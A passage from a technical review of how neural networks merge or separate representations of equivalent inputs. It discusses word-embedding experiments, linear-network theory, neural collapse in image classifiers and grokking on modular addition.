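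The class weights had mostly merged in the run with 500 examples, as this calculation requires, but remained scattered in the run with five. Gradient descent adds multiples of the embeddings seen at a position to that position's class weights. The weights therefore grow longer at a position where the five vegetables drawn happen to be common words, which have long embeddings, than at one where they are rare. With 500 draws, each vegetable position gets a similar mix of common and rare words, so the differences average out.

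An example with two-word sentences shows how this leads to errors. Classes A and B call for the same concept at the first position and different concepts at the second. All the class weights have length 1, except that B's weights at the first position have length 2 because of the words that happened to be drawn. A new sentence from A has a common word of length 2 followed by a rare word of length 0.5. A scores $2 + 0.5 = 2.5$, but B scores $4 - 0.25 = 3.75$, so the network wrongly picks B. If both words had length 1, A would win by 2 to 1.5. In the full task, a class typically shares about eleven of its fifteen concepts with its closest competitor, so the decision can depend on four words, some of them rare.

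Laurent and colleagues point out that this failure requires a balance of common and rare words. If a few words made up nearly all the data, the rare ones would hardly matter. Under the $1/i$ distribution, the 20 most common words of a concept account for about 55 per cent of its draws, and the other 380 account for the rest.

LayerNorm raised accuracy from 45 to 100 per cent on the same training distribution, which is better evidence of cause than a correlation between merging and accuracy would be. However, LayerNorm also makes the vectors longer and exempts the embeddings from weight decay, and these changes may have contributed to the gain. Most likely, equal lengths helped this network generalise from five examples but weren't necessary with 500.

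### What the theorems assume

Laurent and colleagues prove three theorems about the weights that training should favour. All three assume unlimited data, meaning that the loss is an average over every sentence the classes can generate. The theorems on full merging also assume a symmetry among the classes. For any class, the number of classes that differ from it at $r$ positions and have a given concept at a given position must be proportional to the number of all possible sequences that do. This holds exactly if every possible sequence is a class, but only roughly if the classes are 1,000 sequences chosen at random.

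The theorem for the plain network with equal word frequencies states that the merged arrangement has the lowest possible penalised loss. Write $n$ for the number of concepts, $M$ for the number of words, $K$ for the number of classes, $L$ for the sentence length and $\lambda$ for the strength of weight decay. The length of every embedding is $\sqrt{\tau/M}$, where $\tau$ is the value of $t$ that minimises

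$$H(t) = \log\!\left(1 - \frac{K}{n^L} + \frac{K}{n^L}\big(1 + (n-1)e^{-\eta t}\big)^L\right) + \lambda t, \qquad \eta = \frac{n}{n-1}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{MKL}} .$$

The logarithm is the classification loss and $\lambda t$ is the penalty. At the minimum, the squared embedding entries add up to $\tau$, and so do the squared class weights. For the experiment with five examples per class, the formula predicts a length of 1.42, and the observed average was 1.41. Under an extra technical condition on the classes, Laurent and colleagues also prove the converse, that every arrangement with the lowest loss is merged.

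For unequal frequencies without LayerNorm, they assume that every possible concept sequence is a class and that weight decay is not too strong. They consider arrangements in which embeddings of the same concept share a direction but may differ in length, while the class weights are merged with length $c$. The gradient of the loss vanishes at such an arrangement only if a word that makes up a fraction $\mu$ of its concept's draws has an embedding of length $r$ satisfying

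$$\frac{\lambda}{L}\,\frac{r}{c}\left(n - 1 + \exp\!\Big(\frac{n}{n-1}\, c\, r\Big)\right) = \mu .$$

A further equation fixes $c$. The left-hand side increases with $r$, so a more common word must have a longer embedding. Laurent and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that these arrangements have the lowest possible loss.

Every length that solves the equation is positive, so by the margin calculation the network classifies every possible sentence correctly at such a point. Gradient descent would not move away from it. The embeddings therefore remain different even with unlimited data, which makes the counterexample stronger than the experiment alone does.

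The theorem for the LayerNorm network shows that words with the same role again merge fully after LayerNorm, whatever their frequencies, provided that every word sometimes occurs and the symmetry assumption holds. Their raw embeddings may still differ in length, so two words can have identical vectors after LayerNorm but different ones before it.

Laurent and colleagues also found the same kind of merging when LayerNorm had adjustable weights. Word embeddings merged in two-layer transformers trained on the classification task, whether frequencies were equal or long-tailed, and in one trained to predict the next word. In a deeper network trained on a four-level grammar, with an architecture matched to that grammar, phrases with the same role merged at the corresponding layer. Laurent and colleagues did not test whether the networks needed this merging.

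### Two embeddings that differ without changing any output

The long and short embeddings lead to the same predicted class but different scores. An even simpler example keeps the scores the same. Give cheese the embedding $e + v$ and butter the embedding $e - v$, and suppose that the next layer, $U$, sends $v$ to zero. Then

$$U(e+v) = Ue + Uv = Ue = Ue - Uv = U(e-v).$$

If $e = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 3)$, the embeddings are $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$. They are 6 apart and point in different directions, but with a single output weight vector $(2, 0)$, both produce an output of 2. Since a sentence's score is a sum over its positions, replacing one word with the other leaves the score of every sentence unchanged, including sentences of lengths that never occurred in training. Generalisation therefore requires neither identical embeddings nor a shared direction.

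The trained network has plenty of room for such differences. In the run with equal frequencies, the class weights lie almost entirely in a plane, which leaves 98 of the 100 dimensions nearly unused. Adding a different vector from those dimensions to each of the 1,200 embeddings would give every word a distinct embedding and barely change the scores.

Weight decay removes such differences. The penalty on the two embeddings is proportional to

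$$\|e+v\|^2 + \|e-v\|^2 = 2\|e\|^2 + 2\|v\|^2 ,$$

because the cross terms cancel. The outputs do not depend on $v$, so setting $v$ to zero lowers the penalty and leaves the classification loss as it was. The same argument applies to any number of words: remove from each embedding whatever part the class weights ignore, and the outputs stay the same while the penalty falls or stays equal. At a minimum of the penalised loss, no embedding has an unused part.

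Weight decay shrinks $v$ gradually. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the decay strength of 0.001 that Laurent and colleagues used, each step multiplies $v$ by 0.9999 as long as the class weights still give it no effect on the output, so $v$ halves about every 6,900 steps. Without weight decay, $v$ would keep its random initial value. The plots from the runs without weight decay wouldn't show this, because they project the 100 dimensions onto two.

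LayerNorm also discourages unused differences, because it fixes the total length of each vector. Suppose that $e$ and $v$ are perpendicular and equally long, and that the entries of each average zero. After LayerNorm, the useful part has length 7.1 instead of 10, so the class weights must be 1.4 times as long to produce the same scores, which doubles their penalty.

However, weight decay doesn't remove every difference between equivalent words. It leaves potato's embedding longer than achojcha's because length affects the scores. Lengthening a word's embedding raises the penalty by the same amount whether the word is common or rare, but it improves the scores of many sentences if the word is common and few if it is rare.

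### Which pressures tie hidden vectors to the task

Braun and colleagues extend the argument to every solution of a two-layer linear network, $y = W_2 W_1 x$, that reaches the lowest possible squared error on its training data. The first layer can represent equivalent inputs differently by passing on information the task doesn't need, provided the output layer discards or cancels it.

In the $e \pm v$ example, the output layer ignores the irrelevant part. An output layer can also cancel the irrelevant part. Suppose the input is a pair of numbers $(a, b)$ and the correct output is $a$. The hidden layer could compute $(a + b,\ b)$ and the output layer could subtract the second entry from the first. Inputs with the same $a$ and different $b$ are equivalent, but their hidden vectors differ. Braun and colleagues derive equations that cover both possibilities and describe the complete set of solutions.

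They then ask which solutions remain when training must satisfy a further requirement. In the table, the columns of $X$ are the training inputs, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| Solutions with minimum training error | Quantity also minimised | Similarities between hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|
| General | None | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | $\|W_2W_1\|^2$ | Almost arbitrary |
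| Minimum representation-norm | $\|W_1X\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2$ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | $\|W_1\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2$ | Fixed by the training data |

"Fixed" means that the inner product between every pair of hidden vectors is the same in all solutions of that type, so the hidden vectors of any two such solutions differ only by a rotation or reflection. To show how much freedom the general and least-squares solutions leave, Braun and colleagues used a task where a network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy. They found weights that solved the task perfectly while the items' hidden vectors traced the outline of an elephant.

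Minimum weight-norm solutions always represent inputs with equal outputs identically. Minimum representation-norm solutions do the same for training inputs but not necessarily for new ones, because minimising the representation norm does not constrain how the first layer maps directions absent from the training data.

Good performance on new data does not select either of these types. The error on any dataset depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, and many different hidden layers give the same product. The same goes for robustness to noise in the inputs. If independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is added to each input entry, the expected loss is

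$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|W_2W_1\|^2 + \text{constant},$$

which again contains only the product. It favours least-squares solutions, whose hidden vectors are almost arbitrary.

Noise in the weights has a different effect. If the noise in each layer is suitably scaled, the expected loss is lowest when $\|W_1X\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2$ is as small as possible, which only minimum representation-norm solutions achieve. In the $e \pm v$ example, the difference between the two words has no effect on the output as long as the output weights cancel it exactly, but noise in those weights prevents exact cancellation. If each output weight receives independent noise of variance $s^2$, and $e$ and $v$ are perpendicular, the output for either word acquires an error of variance $s^2(\|e\|^2 + \|v\|^2)$. With $e = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 3)$, this is $10s^2$, compared with $s^2$ if $v$ were zero.

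Braun and colleagues have no complete description of the solutions for nonlinear networks, but they tested whether the hidden activations in these networks can also change without changing the predictions. They trained a network with 1,024 ReLU units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels for the whole training set stayed the same.

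They also made changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as adding hidden units with no outgoing connections. Like $v$, these units respond to the input without affecting the output. Across eight trained networks, such changes did not increase test error when there was almost no noise. But noise in the weights raised test error faster in the networks with extra units than in the originals.

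### Inferring necessity from merged vectors

If a network merges equivalent words and generalises, these results make it risky to conclude that it needed to merge them. Weight decay pulls equivalent words together whether or not accuracy depends on it, and training itself can also favour small weights. Testing whether a trained network's behaviour depends on merging requires changing the hidden vectors while keeping the outputs fixed. Braun and colleagues do this and find that their networks' behaviour does not depend on merging.

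But their analysis concerns which solutions exist, and says nothing about how easily training finds them. A difference that is harmless in a finished network can still slow down learning. Suppose that cheese and butter have the embeddings $e + v$ and $e - v$, with $e$ and $v$ perpendicular, and that the class weights for some position have not yet learned to ignore $v$. If cheese appears there in a training sentence, a gradient step adds $a(e + v)$ to the correct class's weights, for some positive $a$. Butter's contribution to that class's score then changes by

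$$a(e+v)\cdot(e-v) = a\big(\|e\|^2 - \|v\|^2\big).$$

After a training step on cheese, butter's score rises as much as cheese's if $v$ is zero, and doesn't change if $v$ is as long as $e$. With $e = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 3)$, cheese gains $10a$ and butter loses $8a$, so a step that improves one word's score worsens the other's. Once both words have appeared there equally often, with steps of the same size, the contributions of $v$ cancel and the class weights point along $e$ alone. With merged embeddings, the weights point that way after a single example.

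## Image classifiers trained on true and on random labels

The labels in Laurent and colleagues' task did not directly indicate which words belonged together. An image classifier's labels do indicate which images belong together, because images with the same label are equivalent for its task. After long training, training images with the same label have nearly the same vector in the last layer before the output. This also happens when researchers assign the labels at random, so nearly identical vectors alone can't show that a network has learned anything about the images.

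### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three standard designs of image network on seven datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to the large photograph collection ImageNet. They continued well past the point where the networks stopped making errors on the training images. Cross-entropy is still positive at that point and keeps falling as the correct class's lead over the others grows. During this stage they observed four trends in the last-layer vectors, which they call neural collapse:

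- The vectors of training images with the same label converge to the mean for their class.
- The class means end up equally far from the overall mean and at the largest equal angles to one another.
- The output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's choice of class comes to match whichever class mean is nearest.

The second trend produces a simplex, which for three classes is an equilateral triangle, the same shape that Laurent and colleagues found in their word embeddings. For $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means, measured from the overall mean, is $-1/(C-1)$. With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees.

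Hui and colleagues measure the first trend with the variance ratio, which is the spread within classes divided by the spread between them. Suppose a network maps two images of cats to the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), and two images of lorries to (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The class means are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each at a squared distance of 9 from the overall mean, and every image is at a squared distance of 1 from its class mean. The ratio is therefore 1/9, or about 0.11. If training halves each image's distance from its class mean, the ratio falls to about 0.03.

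Papyan and colleagues use a related quantity, $\text{Tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^\dagger)/C$, where $\Sigma_W$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the covariance matrices within and between classes, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, a matrix inverse that ignores directions with no spread. This quantity counts only the spread within classes along directions in which the class means differ. In the example, the means differ horizontally and the images of each class differ vertically, so the quantity is zero although no two vectors coincide. Ten class means differ in at most nine directions, while the last-layer vectors of ResNet-18, a common image network, have 512 dimensions, so a value near zero does not rule out spread within classes in most directions.

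### Why the label is enough to merge two images

A sufficiently flexible network can send each training image to almost any vector, whatever it does with the others. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, therefore leave the images and the earlier layers out of the analysis and treat each last-layer vector as a free variable. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, study this model with cross-entropy and weight decay. For $N$ training images, the quantity to minimise is

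$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(Wh_i+b,\,y_i) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|h_i\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $h_i$ is the vector of image $i$, $y_i$ is its label, and $W$ and $b$ belong to the output layer.

A short argument shows why two vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$ with the same label must coincide at the minimum. Replace both with their midpoint. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the vector, so its value at the midpoint is no higher than the average of its values at $h_1$ and $h_2$. The penalty on the vectors falls, because

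$$2\left\|\frac{h_1+h_2}{2}\right\|^2 = \|h_1\|^2+\|h_2\|^2-\frac{1}{2}\|h_1-h_2\|^2 .$$

Any arrangement that gives different vectors to two images with the same label can therefore be improved. The argument resembles the one for cheese and butter, except that the output layer no longer has to be insensitive to the difference between the vectors. It depends only on the images' labels, so it applies equally to two cats and to a cat and a lorry that happen to share a label.

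Zhu and colleagues also prove that the class means form a simplex at every minimum if the classes are equally common and the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are classes. If there are more dimensions than classes, there are no inferior local minima where gradient descent could get stuck.

The shape that the class means form depends on details of training. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) analyses the same kind of model with squared error and labels coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. As the penalty on $b$ increases, the class means, measured from the origin, change from forming a simplex to being mutually perpendicular.

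In a real network, weight decay usually acts on the weights of every layer and only indirectly on the last-layer vectors. Zhu and colleagues compared this kind of penalty with one applied directly to the last-layer vectors in ResNet-18. Both produced similar collapse, and the test accuracies on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were 77.9 and 78.4 per cent. The assumption that the network can map any image to any last-layer vector is harder to accept, and they tested it with random labels.

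### Random labels

Zhu and colleagues replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones, then trained four-layer networks and ResNet-18s of several widths. Networks that were wide enough fitted all the random labels, and their last-layer vectors collapsed, so that images with the same label had nearly the same vector. This suggests that the merging does not depend on visual similarity within a class. Narrower networks made more training errors, and their vectors collapsed less.

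Nothing these networks learned about the labels could help with new images. If a new image also gets a random label, the expected accuracy is 10 per cent whatever the network does. Feldman's memorisation score for each training label is about 0.9, because the network gets the label right with probability 1 when the example is in the training set and 0.1 when it is not. Ordinary training therefore produces a counterpart to the classifier that Hui and colleagues constructed, which has perfect training clusters and gives random answers elsewhere.

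This result is strong evidence against treating merged training vectors as a sign of benign learning. It is weaker evidence about exact merging, because Zhu and colleagues measured collapse using a quantity from Papyan and colleagues that does not capture spread in directions that don't separate the class means. The result also concerns only the last layer. Anagnostidis and colleagues found that a network can fit random labels while its earlier layers become more useful for the true labels.

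Training puts the same pressure on a network to merge the images of a class whether the labels are true or random. With true labels, however, the images of a class share features, and the earlier layers can use those features to bring the representation of a new cat image closer to those of other cat images. A network trained on true labels therefore need not merge its images by memorising them.

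### Collapse on new images

Hui and colleagues distinguish three claims that "neural collapse" can refer to. In each, $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are distinct points, one for each of $k$ classes, and the vectors converge as training continues indefinitely.

| | Where the vectors converge | Necessary for generalisation? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train collapse | Each training image goes to the point for its label | No | No |
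| Weak test collapse | Each new image goes to one of the $k$ points | No | No |
| Strong test collapse | Each new image goes to the point for its most probable class | No | Yes |

Train collapse is unnecessary for generalisation because a network can generalise without closely fitting its training set. Hui and colleagues point to networks that see each training example at most once, as often happens with very large datasets. In earlier experiments, such networks could match the accuracy of networks that fit their training data completely.

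Weak test collapse is easy to add to any classifier. Extra layers can convert the network's decision into a vector with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 elsewhere, which sends every input to one of $k$ points. If the original network classified 60 per cent of new images correctly, so does the new one. Therefore, even if new images merge, one cannot infer the network's accuracy without knowing which images went to which point.

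Strong test collapse guarantees good predictions, but Hui and colleagues define it as holding for training sets of every size, which rules it out in practice. One can still ask how closely new images cluster around the right points after a network has trained on one large dataset.

They measured this with ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets. They kept training each network after it stopped making errors on its training set, until the training loss was below 0.00001. The variance ratio usually became very small on training images, although it stayed noticeably above zero in some runs on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. On test images it never became negligible. To measure weak test collapse, they replaced the class means with the centres that a clustering algorithm found among the test vectors. This lowered the ratio, but it still did not approach zero.

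The weak measure is more informative here, because prediction errors alone keep the strong one above zero. Suppose two classes have points at 1 and −1, and every new image lands exactly on one of these points, but 5 per cent land on the wrong one. The class means become 0.9 and −0.9, and the variance within each class is $1-0.81=0.19$. The strong ratio is then $0.19/0.81$, or about 0.23, while the weak ratio is zero. Hui and colleagues found a weak ratio above zero too, so their test vectors must have been scattered instead of all landing exactly on the class points.

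These networks can generalise despite the scatter because a new image's vector only has to be nearer to the right class mean than to any other. Papyan and colleagues found that on test images, too, the network's classification came to match the nearest training mean. Under that rule, a vector is classified correctly if its distance from the right mean is less than half the distance between two means. For ten classes in a simplex, the square of this half-distance is 0.56 times the squared distance from a mean to the centre. If all new images' vectors were equally far from their class means, the ratio could therefore be 0.5 with no errors.

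### More data moves the two measures in opposite directions

Hui and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a VGG network on subsets of a clothing dataset. They stopped each run when the training loss reached one millionth. With more data, the variance ratio rose on training images and fell on test images, so ranking these networks by how tightly their training images had merged would have put them in the wrong order.

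The ratio may have risen on training images partly because larger training sets take longer for their vectors to merge. Hui and colleagues expect the ratio to reach zero for every training-set size if training continues indefinitely. On test images, the ratio fell as accuracy improved, but they warn against concluding that one caused the other. They argue that a network with widely scattered test vectors would make noisy decisions, so any improvement in accuracy has to reduce the scatter to some extent.

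Even that is true only of scatter that affects the output. With the two cats at (3, 30) and (3, −30) and the two lorries at (−3, 30) and (−3, −30), the variance ratio is now 100, but an output layer that uses only the first coordinate classifies all four correctly.

### Does merging explain late improvement?

Papyan and colleagues take a more favourable view of collapse, partly because test accuracy often kept rising after the training errors had gone. It rose in 18 of their 21 combinations of network and dataset and fell in the other three. The median change was a gain of 0.35 percentage points, and the largest fall was from 65.0 to 62.4 per cent, for DenseNet on ImageNet. For each combination, they tried several learning rates and kept the one with the lowest test error at the end of training, which favours runs that improve late.

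Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, attribute the improvement to growing margins. The margin of a training image is the gap between the score of its correct class and the highest score of any other class. Suppose two classes lie on a line, one with points at 1 and 3 and the other with points at −1 and −3, with the boundary at 0. The nearest points are 1 away from the boundary. If each class merges at its mean, every point is 2 away.

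Training pushes margins up even when every answer is already right. An image with margin $m$ has a cross-entropy of at least $\log(1+e^{-m})$, so if the losses of all training images add up to 0.00001, every margin must be at least 11.5. Gao and colleagues combine this with an upper bound on test error. When the classes are equally common, its main term is

$$\frac{\mathfrak{R}}{C}\sum_{y\neq y'}\frac{1}{\gamma_{y,y'}},$$

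where $\gamma_{y,y'}$ is the margin between classes $y$ and $y'$ on the training set, and $\mathfrak{R}$ measures how well networks of the given kind can fit random patterns. As the margins grow, the bound falls.

A smaller upper bound on error does not guarantee a smaller error. The size of a margin also depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling $W$ doubles every margin without changing any prediction. The bound must then cover a wider family of networks to include the larger scores, which also increases $\mathfrak{R}$. Larger margins are therefore not evidence of better generalisation unless they have grown relative to the weights.

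Random labels pose a more serious problem for the margin account. When a wide network fits them with a loss close to zero, its margins grow as well, but it still gets 90 per cent of new labels wrong. A valid bound on its error on new images must therefore be at least 0.9. If the same kind of network reaches similar margins with true labels, the bound has the same value and guarantees almost nothing. The account could still be correct if random labels lead to smaller margins relative to the weights, but one would have to measure them.

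Gao and colleagues also show that equally collapsed networks can differ in test accuracy. They fixed the output weights at the corners of a simplex, which determines where the class means end up, and trained the other layers on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They kept the random seed the same and changed only which corner belonged to which class in ten runs, then rotated the whole simplex in another ten. All the networks fitted their training sets with a loss near zero, but their test accuracies varied considerably.

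Their explanation is that networks never reach a perfect simplex, so some pairs of classes have smaller margins than others, and it helps if those are pairs that look alike, such as cats and dogs. Zhu and colleagues found a similar variation when they trained networks on true labels with three optimisation methods. All three produced collapse on the training images, but their accuracies on new images differed notably. Mixon and colleagues say that collapse helps the output layer to generalise if the earlier layers already do, which fits these results better than the same claim without the condition would.

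### Networks trained not to collapse

In these comparisons, collapse stays roughly constant while accuracy varies. Testing whether accuracy depends on collapse requires preventing collapse, which van Rossem and Saxe's parity experiment did not do. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) does this by adding a penalty against collapse to the training loss. The angles between the class means then differed strongly from those of a simplex, but the networks still generalised.

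The paper's alternative explanation is that networks generalise when they reach flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and that collapse is one way to reach them. This would explain why collapse and good accuracy so often occur together, even if collapse is not necessary. Braun and colleagues found a related connection in linear networks, where noise in the weights favoured solutions that merge equivalent training inputs.

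*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) also compares a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained under a penalty against collapse, and reports that a proposed measure of generalisation works in both. This supports the measure but is weaker evidence on whether merging helps. The penalised network trained on 40,000 images for 250 passes and the normal one on 50,000 images for 400, so a difference in accuracy between them could have come from the amount of training.

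These results support Hui and colleagues' conclusion that image classifiers can generalise without neural collapse. They do not show whether the networks could generalise without any clustering. A penalty can stop the vectors for two cat images from becoming identical while leaving them much closer to each other than to the vector for any lorry image, which is enough for the nearest-mean rule to work.

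### A few wrong labels spread out the new images

Training sets usually contain some wrong labels, a milder condition than fully random labelling. In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) trained networks with nine hidden layers to distinguish two classes from each of four image datasets. They selected between 2.5 and 40 per cent of the training images and gave each a label drawn at random from the two. On average, half of the selected images kept their true label, so at most about a fifth of the set was mislabelled.

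They then measured memorisation by how far the selected images had moved from where the network puts new images of the same true class:

$$\text{mem} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{selected}} \|h(x_i) - h^*_{\text{true class of } i}\| ,$$

where $h^*$ is the mean vector of the test images in that class. Unlike Feldman's definition, this one does refer to hidden vectors. It is large when the network has pulled a mislabelled cat away from the region where it puts unfamiliar cats.

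As memorisation increased, the test images of each class spread further apart, which Nguyen and colleagues call dilation. Up to moderate amounts of memorisation, the square root of Papyan and colleagues' ratio on test images rose roughly linearly with memorisation. Nguyen and colleagues attribute dilation to the network's limited flexibility. A cat image mislabelled as a dog still looks like other cats, so the network can't easily move its vector towards the dogs without also disturbing the vectors of similar cats that it has never seen.

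The model with free vectors can't produce this effect because it has no new images and no limit on what the network can separate. Training images can still merge when their labels are wrong, as happened in the networks trained on entirely random labels. The damage appears in the spread of new images, so checking only the training vectors would miss it.

Changing the loss can reduce this damage. Label smoothing replaces the target probabilities of 1 and 0 with less extreme ones, in these experiments 0.95 and 0.05. Networks trained this way showed the same linear relation between memorisation and dilation as those trained with ordinary cross-entropy, but they memorised less at a given level of noise, and their test accuracy was higher in nearly every case. Training with squared error produced a different relation between memorisation and dilation.

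### Earlier layers

Merging by label in the last layer happens only one step before the output, which has to be nearly the same for images with the same label. If the merging began in earlier layers, the network would discard differences between images sooner. Hui and colleagues looked for this in a small network with three hidden layers, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most strongly, the middle one later and less, and the first one least. They call this result preliminary and could not tell whether the earlier layers would eventually collapse completely. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) cites later work that also found collapse in intermediate layers, again weaker than in the last.

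An image network can therefore represent two pictures of cats differently through most of its layers and similarly only near the end. The differences in its earlier layers remain available for later tasks, whereas Hui and colleagues found that networks with more strongly collapsed last layers did worse when they had to learn finer distinctions.

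## Transformers that memorise and then generalise on modular arithmetic

Addition modulo 5 works like a clock with five hours, where counting past 4 returns to 0. The pairs (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 0) all sum to 4, so they are equivalent inputs for a network that only has to output the sum. Each of the five possible sums comes from five of the 25 pairs.

Small transformers trained on larger versions of this task first memorise their training pairs, and only much later give correct sums for new pairs. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". It lets them compare the same network on the same training set before and after it generalises, whereas comparing random image labels with true ones requires training two networks.

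### Perfect training accuracy, then a long wait

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 113. The input is two numbers followed by an equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the equals sign. Each number is an arbitrary symbol to the network, so the input doesn't show that 3 lies between 2 and 4. Four attention heads copy information from the two numbers to the equals sign, each in proportions set by its own attention weights. A layer of 512 ReLU neurons then processes the result.

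Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs, or about 34 of the 113 pairs for each sum. The network had memorised these after about 1,400 passes through the data. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes, then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

The delay between memorising and generalising was longer with less weight decay, and the networks did not generalise at all without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. With enough training data, the training and test losses fell together, so there was no delay.

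### Adding by rotating

The trained network turns addition into rotation. With modulus 5, each step of 1 is a turn of 72 degrees, so 1 becomes 72 degrees and 3 becomes 216. Adding them gives 288 degrees, the position of 4. The pairs (2, 2) and (4, 0) reach the same position, as 144 + 144 and 288 + 0. Sums of 5 or more wrap round without an extra step. For example, 4 + 4 gives 576 degrees, which is a full turn plus 216, the position of 3.

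The embeddings hold the sine and cosine of each angle. If $w$ is the angle for a step of 1, the attention heads and neurons combine them using the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The output layer then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

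For a fixed $c$, this is a weighted sum of two quantities the network has already computed, so a linear layer can compute it. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. For the pair (1, 3), candidate 4 scores 1, candidates 0 and 3 score 0.31, and candidates 1 and 2 score −0.81.

With modulus 113, a single rotation speed barely distinguishes some wrong candidates from the correct answer. If each step of 1 rotates by 14/113 of a full turn, a candidate 8 away from the correct answer scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. If each step rotates by 35/113 of a turn, the same candidate scores −0.99, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five speeds, which they call key frequencies. Removing any one of them from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it.

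*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) describes the same algorithm in a recurrent network, but networks can also solve the task in other ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms.

### Merging in the directions that the output layer reads

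The quantities that go into the first identity differ between equivalent pairs, even though the result is the same. With modulus 5:

| Pair | $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$ | $\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | −0.25 | −0.56 | 0.31 |
| (2, 2) | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| (4, 0) | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

The products differ because each mixes the sum of the two numbers with their difference. For example,

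$$\cos(wa)\cos(wb) = \tfrac12\cos(w(a+b)) + \tfrac12\cos(w(a-b)).$$

A layer that holds both products represents the three pairs differently, but a later layer that subtracts one product from the other computes the same value for all three. Braun and colleagues' linear networks could cancel irrelevant information in the same way.

Nanda and colleagues found this pattern in the trained transformer:

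| Part of the network | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | Each number separately |
| Attention weights | The difference between a wave in $a$ and the same wave in $b$ |
| Most of the 512 neurons | Products of waves in $a$ and $b$ |
| Ten directions that the output layer reads | Almost entirely the sum |

The ten directions are a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies. Waves in the sum account for between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance along them. The output layer nearly ignores the other 502 dimensions. If $h$ is the vector of neuron activations and $R$ is the matrix that extracts the ten directions, two equivalent pairs $u$ and $v$ have

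$$Rh(u) \approx Rh(v), \qquad \text{although } h(u) \text{ and } h(v) \text{ can be far apart.}$$

This is merging in a subspace, because the difference between $h(u)$ and $h(v)$ lies almost entirely in directions that have little effect on the output, like the vector $v$ in the cheese and butter example.

Nanda and colleagues also altered the activations to test which parts mattered. Keeping only the ten directions halved the test loss, from 0.00000024 to 0.00000012. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving every answer the same probability. In another test, they kept only the parts of the neurons' activations that were waves in the sum. This made the activations for equivalent pairs identical in the altered neurons, and the loss fell by 77 per cent. So merging the pairs completely would do no harm at this layer, but the network had reached nearly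 perfect accuracy without merging them completely.

None of these tests shows that merging is necessary, even in the ten directions. Removing those directions removes the network's information about the sum, so the network would fail whether or not equivalent pairs had merged there. Because the scores are a linear function of the ten coordinates, merging in those directions is almost the same as equivalent pairs getting the same scores. But the network can answer correctly without matching scores, as long as the correct answer scores highest for each pair.

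### The general solution forms before accuracy rises

Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies to track how the network moved from memorising to adding. At each stage of training, they measured how well it did on the training pairs with those frequencies removed from its scores, and how well it did with only those frequencies kept.

Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed, but the network was coming to rely on the key frequencies. Removing them did increasing damage, and the loss calculated from only those frequencies began to fall. The rotation algorithm was already forming, but the full network still failed on new pairs because memorised contributions also affected the scores. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, weight decay removed most of these contributions, and the test loss dropped suddenly.

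To be accurate on new pairs, the network therefore had to learn to represent the sum and to stop other differences between pairs from affecting the output. It could block those differences without removing them from the hidden vector, and many of them remained there after training.

### Attention patterns that merge and hidden vectors that do not

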